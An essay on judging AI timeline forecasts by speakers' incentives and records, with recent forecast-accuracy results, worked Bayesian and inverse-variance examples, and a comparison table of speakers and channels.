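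Forecasters kept underestimating AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025, only 23% of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

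The panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carried a $1 million prize. The least confident quarter of experts gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the forecast came true 14 years before the deadline. Few of these experts can have thought that likely by 2026, though the early solution doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong.

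One forecaster in Taylor's collection missed in the other direction, giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast was off by less than a year. A yes-or-no score gives it the same penalty as if the problem had remained unsolved until 2100, which is another reason to record how far off each forecast was.

The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. The question requires the AI to have worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal to have published the proof, so it could stay open well after mathematicians have accepted a proof.

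The panel also underestimated progress in programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

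Older surveys of AI researchers have a less one-sided record. The combined forecast of the 352 respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey was that AI would translate languages about as well as an amateur by 2024 and write good high-school essays by 2026. The translation date was about right, but the essay date was roughly three years too late, since chatbots were already writing such essays in 2023.

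### Are interested speakers too early and neutral ones too late?

In these records, people with little to gain from early dates often gave dates that were too late for technical milestones, while company leaders often gave dates that were too early for AI's economic effects. A speaker's neutrality is therefore not enough reason to trust their forecasts. The evidence about technical milestones is much better than the evidence about economic effects.

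Superforecasters answered questions that someone else had chosen in advance, so nobody could pick out their worst answers afterwards. The case against company leaders depends on a handful of predictions that people remember partly because they were wrong, such as Musk's about robotaxis and Sam Altman's admitted expectation that GPT-4 would change the software business faster than it did. Many of the boldest economic forecasts, including Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, are not due yet.

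Academics have made the same mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. He was working part-time for Google, but he had built his career at a university. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and he later said he had spoken too broadly. Hinton and the executives may have been wrong for a simpler reason than self-interest. People who build a technology notice its abilities sooner than the obstacles to using it.

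One economic effect of AI arrived sooner than even enthusiasts expected. Around the end of 2024, the forecasting group AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
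|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified score (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Revenue was almost twice the forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, also underestimated revenue. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been much too pessimistic about it and somewhat too optimistic about test results, which she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Enthusiasts are therefore not always too early about economics. They may overestimate how fast other businesses and workers will change, yet underestimate how fast customers will start paying for AI.

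The Cybench result is a reason to be careful when correcting for incentives, because even a real incentive can have less effect than an outsider expects. Some respondents gave low forecasts because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, which might bring more scrutiny. The best reported score was 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

### From test scores to AGI dates

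Someone who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance.

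One explanation is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ over how much we can learn from tests about progress towards AGI. Most tests set tidy problems with quick feedback, while real research involves large, messy projects with many tasks at once. Even if both men predicted next year's scores perfectly, we would still not know which of them to believe about AGI.

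Test scores also often follow trends that anyone can extend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the formula that continued the trend. A good record on such questions may show only that someone can extend a trend, which won't help them predict AGI if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

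Armstrong and Sotala made a similar distinction in 2012. They thought people were fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress from steady work and money, and much worse at predicting insight. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they guessed from the problem's age that one was probably not imminent. The proof came 14 years later, with the help of AI that companies had built largely by adding computing power and data. Grind can produce what looks like insight, which makes it harder to tell which kind of progress AGI still needs.

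A more direct test is due in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, both groups will again have underestimated how fast AI would advance, though that result would depend on one person's idea of AGI.

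## Working out how much weight a statement deserves

After checking a speaker's incentives and record, a reader still has to decide how far to move their own estimate. Simple arithmetic helps, mainly because it makes the reader state their assumptions. The probabilities and error sizes in the worked examples below are invented, and readers should substitute their own.

### How far one statement should move an estimate

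The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which the reader multiplies by the odds they started with:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The chief executive of an AI company then says it will. The reader thinks the executive would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 60% likely if it were false, since an early date attracts investors either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds by 1.5 gives new odds of 0.64, which raises the reader's estimate to about 39%.

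Now suppose a committed sceptic says the same thing. The reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the sceptic would say it if it were true, because changing one's mind in public is painful. If it were false, the reader thinks the probability would be 0.03. The ratio is 10, so the estimate rises to about 81%.

The same assumptions show what the reader should believe if either speaker says that AGI will not arrive by 2030.

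| Speaker | Reader's estimate after "by 2030" | Reader's estimate after "not by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 39% | 10% |
| Committed sceptic | 81% | 24% |

Each speaker's expected answer moves the reader by less than ten points, and each surprising answer moves the reader by at least twenty.

Voters seem to treat newspapers in much this way. Chiang and Knight estimated how endorsements affected American presidential elections in *Media Bias and Influence* (2011). In 2000 the *New York Times* endorsed Al Gore, as everyone expected, and persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch to him, according to a summary from Brown University (2011). The *Denver Post* also endorsed Gore, although Chiang and Knight had put the chance of that at only 35%, and about 3% of its readers switched.

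A biased adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a political leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a neutral expert would say "by 2030" with a probability of 0.7 if it were true and 0.35 if it were false, hearing it from that expert would raise our reader's estimate to only 46%. But the sceptic rarely says anything surprising. On the reader's assumptions, there is only an 11% chance that the sceptic will say "by 2030".

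The result depends heavily on the second probability, which is the hardest to estimate. If the executive would say "by 2030" with a probability of 0.8 when it was false, the reader should move only to 33%. If the sceptic's figure were 0.1 instead of 0.03, the 81% would fall to 56%. A speaker's failed predictions and the penalty for being wrong both help with this estimate. Caruso (2026) notes in *Frontier Watch* that investors sued over Elon Musk's self-driving timelines and lost in 2024, and that the statements were dismissed as "corporate puffery". If a false date carries so small a penalty, the second probability should be high.

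The sceptic's ratio of 10 is also generous. The sceptic doesn't know the future, so the ratio is justified only if the sceptic has seen evidence that is at least ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. It is hard to think of any such evidence that someone could have in 2026, so a real convert should probably leave the reader well below 81%.

Repeating a prediction adds almost no evidence for it, because an executive who said "by 2030" last month will probably say it again this month whether or not it is true.

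### Combining an insider's date with an outsider's

Readers often have to form a single estimate from two conflicting dates. If an AI company researcher says 2028 and a university professor says 2040, the researcher knows more but has a stronger incentive to slant the date.

The reader first corrects each date for the slant they expect. If they think company researchers give dates three years too early on average, they change 2028 to 2031. If they think professors give dates one year too late, they change 2040 to 2039.

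The reader then estimates two kinds of error. One is how far off a person with that much knowledge would typically be even without a slant. The other is how far off the reader's correction for the slant might be. If these errors are unrelated, squaring and adding them gives the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty:

- Researcher: 3² + 4² = 25
- Professor: 8² + 2² = 68

Each date's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. The researcher's share is (1/25) ÷ (1/25 + 1/68), or about 73%, even though the researcher is the more slanted of the two. The combined date is about 2033.

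Uncertainty about a speaker's slant affects how much weight a statement deserves, but the size of the slant doesn't, because the reader has already corrected for it. A researcher whose dates were always exactly five years too early would be as useful as an unbiased one, provided the researcher didn't respond to the correction by making the dates even earlier.

Modest changes to the assumptions can put the professor ahead.

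| Assumption changed | Researcher's variance | Professor's variance | Researcher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 68 | 73% |
| The correction for the researcher's slant could be off by 8 years, not 4 | 73 | 68 | 48% |
| The researcher's knowledge is no better than the professor's (error of 8 years, not 3) | 80 | 68 | 46% |
| The professor's knowledge is better than it seemed (error of 4 years, not 8) | 25 | 20 | 44% |

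The third row may be the most realistic for AGI. Inside knowledge helps most with predictions about a company's next model, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record on AGI itself. The reader might reasonably give the researcher's view nearly all the weight on next spring's test scores and less than half on AGI.

Investors who correct for analysts' bias do better than those who don't. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) studied how traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' recommendations, which tend to be too favourable. Large investors showed no unusual reaction to "buy" and sold on "hold". Small investors bought on "buy", did nothing on "hold", and lost money as a result. A reader of AI timelines can make the same correction. If nearly every AI executive says "about 2030", the reader can treat that answer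 as a "buy" and treat an executive's answer of "2036" as advice to sell.

A government's advisers may change what they say depending on who else is advising it. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do better to drop the less informed one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. A second opinion is therefore not always worth having, at least when the first adviser knows about it.

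### Mistakes in discounting

The easiest mistake is probably to treat speakers who share a source as independent. Suppose five chief executives all say "by 2030", each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached this view separately, the reader could multiply the five ratios and move from 30% to about 76%. If all five relied on the same report, the last four would add almost nothing, and the reader should move only to about 39%.

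The same problem arises among people who don't work for AI companies. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project explained that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because METR had published a new version of its measurements with a faster trend. A reader who had already changed their own timeline because of METR's results would count some of the same evidence twice by adjusting fully again for these revisions.

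Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how severe the loss can be. In the simplest case, *n* equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 means that they all make the same error. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two.

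Shared errors also change the weights that the researcher and the professor deserve. Winkler (1981) developed a way to allow for such errors in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. If the professor gets much of their information from AI companies, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the researcher's, the researcher's weight rises from 73% to about 81%. At a correlation of about 0.6, the professor's date deserves no weight because it is mostly a noisier copy of the researcher's.

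Readers can also discount the same incentive twice. In the first example, the reader's figure of 0.6 already allowed for the executive's interest in early dates. A reader who arrives at 39% and then goes back to 35% because the executive is selling something has discounted that interest again. This mistake is harder to notice when somebody else made the first discount. Kokotajlo had already discounted the surveys of Anthropic's employees, so anyone who moves his date later on the grounds that those employees exaggerate is repeating his correction.

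A speaker's bad motive is not evidence that the claim is false. If the executive would say "by 2030" with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 30%. To go below 30%, the reader would need a reason to think the executive was *more* likely to say it if it were false. For example, a company whose research had stalled might talk about AGI more to keep its investors, while a company that was about to succeed might go quiet to avoid alerting its rivals. But a desire for money doesn't imply this, so the reader has to argue for it in each case.

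*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes close to this mistake. It lists dates that several company leaders gave between 2011 and 2025 and concludes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures" and the need to keep a lead in the AI race. But the dates come from different people, and some are for different milestones. Sam Altman's "a few thousand days" referred to superintelligence, whereas Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Even if the explanation is right, it would be a reason to give these dates less weight, not to expect AGI later than the reader already did.

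Opposite slants don't necessarily cancel out. If an executive says 2028 and a sceptic says 2060, the midpoint is 2044, but there is no reason to expect their slants to be the same size. Averaging more people doesn't help if most of them lean the same way. If nine speakers are each three years too early and one is five years too late, the average is still 2.2 years too early.

Research on American drug approval shows when competing financial interests might cancel out. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs. Advisers with financial ties only to the company that made a drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in that company's favour, compared with advisers who had no ties. For those who sat on that company's advisory boards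 and no rival's, the odds were almost five times as high. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias in their votes.

That balance may not apply to AI timelines. One company's new drug can take sales from another's, so an adviser paid by both has interests on each side. An early AGI date can help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all raise money, so a consultant who works for all three may have a larger interest in early dates than one who works for a single company.

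The reader may not know which way a speaker leans. According to Caruso, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank forecast in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away, but by mid-2026 he had shortened that to about two years and said he had made the first forecast long on purpose. If so, a reader who assumed that a large investor in AI would give too early a date, and so added a few years, would have moved further from what Son privately believed. But the explanation is convenient, since it lets an investor who has changed his mind claim that he knew all along.

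Most people are also more suspicious of their opponents than of their allies. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) reviews experiments in which people saw more bias in others the more they disagreed with them. American students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the president's decision than students who supported it. People also overestimate how much money affects others. In one study, payment made no difference to students' own plans to give blood, but they expected it to affect their peers.

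People seem to expect too much lying as well. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, describes experiments in which participants could win a small bonus by lying, mostly about whether they had correctly guessed the roll of a die. About 30% cheated, but participants overestimated that share by about 14 percentage points on average. Managers who took part predicted that 55% would cheat.

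These results don't show that readers are too suspicious of AI executives. The bonuses were tiny, whereas an AI executive may have billions of dollars at stake, and an executive who sincerely holds a convenient belief isn't lying. The small investors in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's study weren't suspicious enough. Since people can evidently be too suspicious or too trusting, it helps to decide how much to discount a forecast before hearing the date. Readers can also ask whether they would raise the same objection if the speaker had given the opposite date. Someone who dismisses Dario Amodei's forecasts because he sells AI, but never mentions that Gary Marcus sells a sceptical newsletter, is probably choosing objections to suit a conclusion.

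### Asking only people without a stake

The simplest way to avoid this arithmetic would be to ignore everyone who gains from the answer, and Jeff Caruso proposed something close to that in July 2026. He argues that the people with the largest financial stake in AI timelines are "the worst-placed" to issue them, and that no widely cited estimate comes from anyone without such a stake. His project, Frontier Watch, offers an "incentive-isolated" alternative called the Singularity Index.

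The index is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how far AI has progressed towards superintelligence, which would score 1. Experts separately score five areas, including reasoning, autonomy and AI's ability to improve itself, and the project combines their judgements with measurements of what current models can do. The project reports the median and the spread but no individual scores, and publishes nothing until at least ten qualified people have answered. It updates the number only when a round of answers is complete, so that a company's funding announcement can't prompt a change.

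Surveying the experts separately is sensible because they can't copy one another's answers, although they may all have read the same reports beforehand. But the index doesn't give a date. A score of 0.6 could mean that superintelligence is two years away or twenty, depending on how hard the remaining work is. Caruso admits that the end point isn't precisely defined and that choosing the experts is the biggest problem.

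The index also has a conflict of interest, which Caruso discloses. The company behind it, Q16, gives away the basic score but charges for the analysis, and he has a financial interest in the project. He says this gives him an incentive to be accurate, not to favour any particular date. That argument is weaker because customers can't check the accuracy of a score that measures the distance to something with no precise definition. They can tell whether the score is interesting, though, and one that climbs toward 1 will probably sell more subscriptions than one that stays put. The product is also easier to sell to people who distrust the AI companies. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, just as an executive's shares don't show that a forecast of 2028 is wrong.

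Excluding people with a stake can also make advice worse. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied FDA committees too. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a financial conflict, they found that advisers with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but using a broader definition, they found that such advisers were less likely to. They also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect kept conflicted experts off the committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, the opposite of what people worried about industry influence would have wanted.

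Experts with no stake at all may be hard to find. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to groups funded by drug companies. In AI, a professor with no shares may have students who want jobs at Google, or a pension fund full of technology stocks. Careers can matter as much as money. According to a report quoted in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, researchers who have staked their careers on a theory "are likely to resist" accepting that their whole field has found nothing.

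A panel without AI company employees is still worth having as another source with its own errors. In the earlier example, such a panel might reduce the uncertainty about slant from four years to one. But if its members' typical error was eight years instead of three, its variance would be 65, compared with 25 for the company researcher, who would still deserve more weight. The panel would gain more from seeing the companies' internal measurements than from excluding anyone who had ever worked for them.

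### Speakers and channels compared

The same person's statements can deserve different weight in an interview, a company filing and an anonymous survey. The table gives a starting point for each combination of speaker and setting, which the reader should adjust if the speaker's record justifies a different weight. "Access" means access to non-public evidence about AI progress.

| Speaker and channel | Likely slant | Access | What would be informative |
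|---|---|---|---|
| AI company executive, interview or essay | Earlier, or vague | High for the next year or so, uncertain for AGI | A later date than rivals give, or an exact milestone with a probability |
| AI company, securities filing | Toward giving no date | High | Figures for what has already happened, or any dated forecast of AGI |
| AI company executive, testimony to legislators | Earlier when asking for export controls, sometimes later when resisting regulation | High | Support for a rule that would hurt the speaker's company more than its rivals |
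| AI company employee, anonymous survey | Earlier, largely through selection | High in the employee's own area | A change in the same person's answer after joining or leaving |
| Investor who owns AI shares, media appearance | Usually earlier, especially for profits | Moderate, through private company accounts | Selling the shares while predicting slower progress |
| Chip maker, media appearance or conference | Useful AI soon, dangerous AI much later | High for orders, moderate for AI progress | A warning that customers will soon buy fewer chips |
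| Short seller, newsletter or interview | Toward disappointing profits, often with no AGI date | Usually low | An admission that AI is earning more than expected |
| Safety organisation, report or campaign | Earlier, sometimes later to seem respectable | Moderate, often through company data | A move to later dates while raising money, with the reasons published |
| Academics, large survey | Unclear, and often out of date | Low to moderate | A large change when the same people answer the same question again |
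| Professional sceptic, newsletter or book | Later | Usually low | An early date, or an admission that AI has passed a test the sceptic set in advance |
| Politician, speech | Earlier when seeking money, later or silent when resisting regulation | Usually low | A costly policy that makes sense only if the date is right |
| Government testing body, published results | Probably small | High for the models it tests | A measured trend that others can check |
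| Superforecasters, forecasting tournament | Small financial slant, but too late on several recent AI milestones | Usually low | A large move toward earlier or later dates without a widely shared news story behind it |
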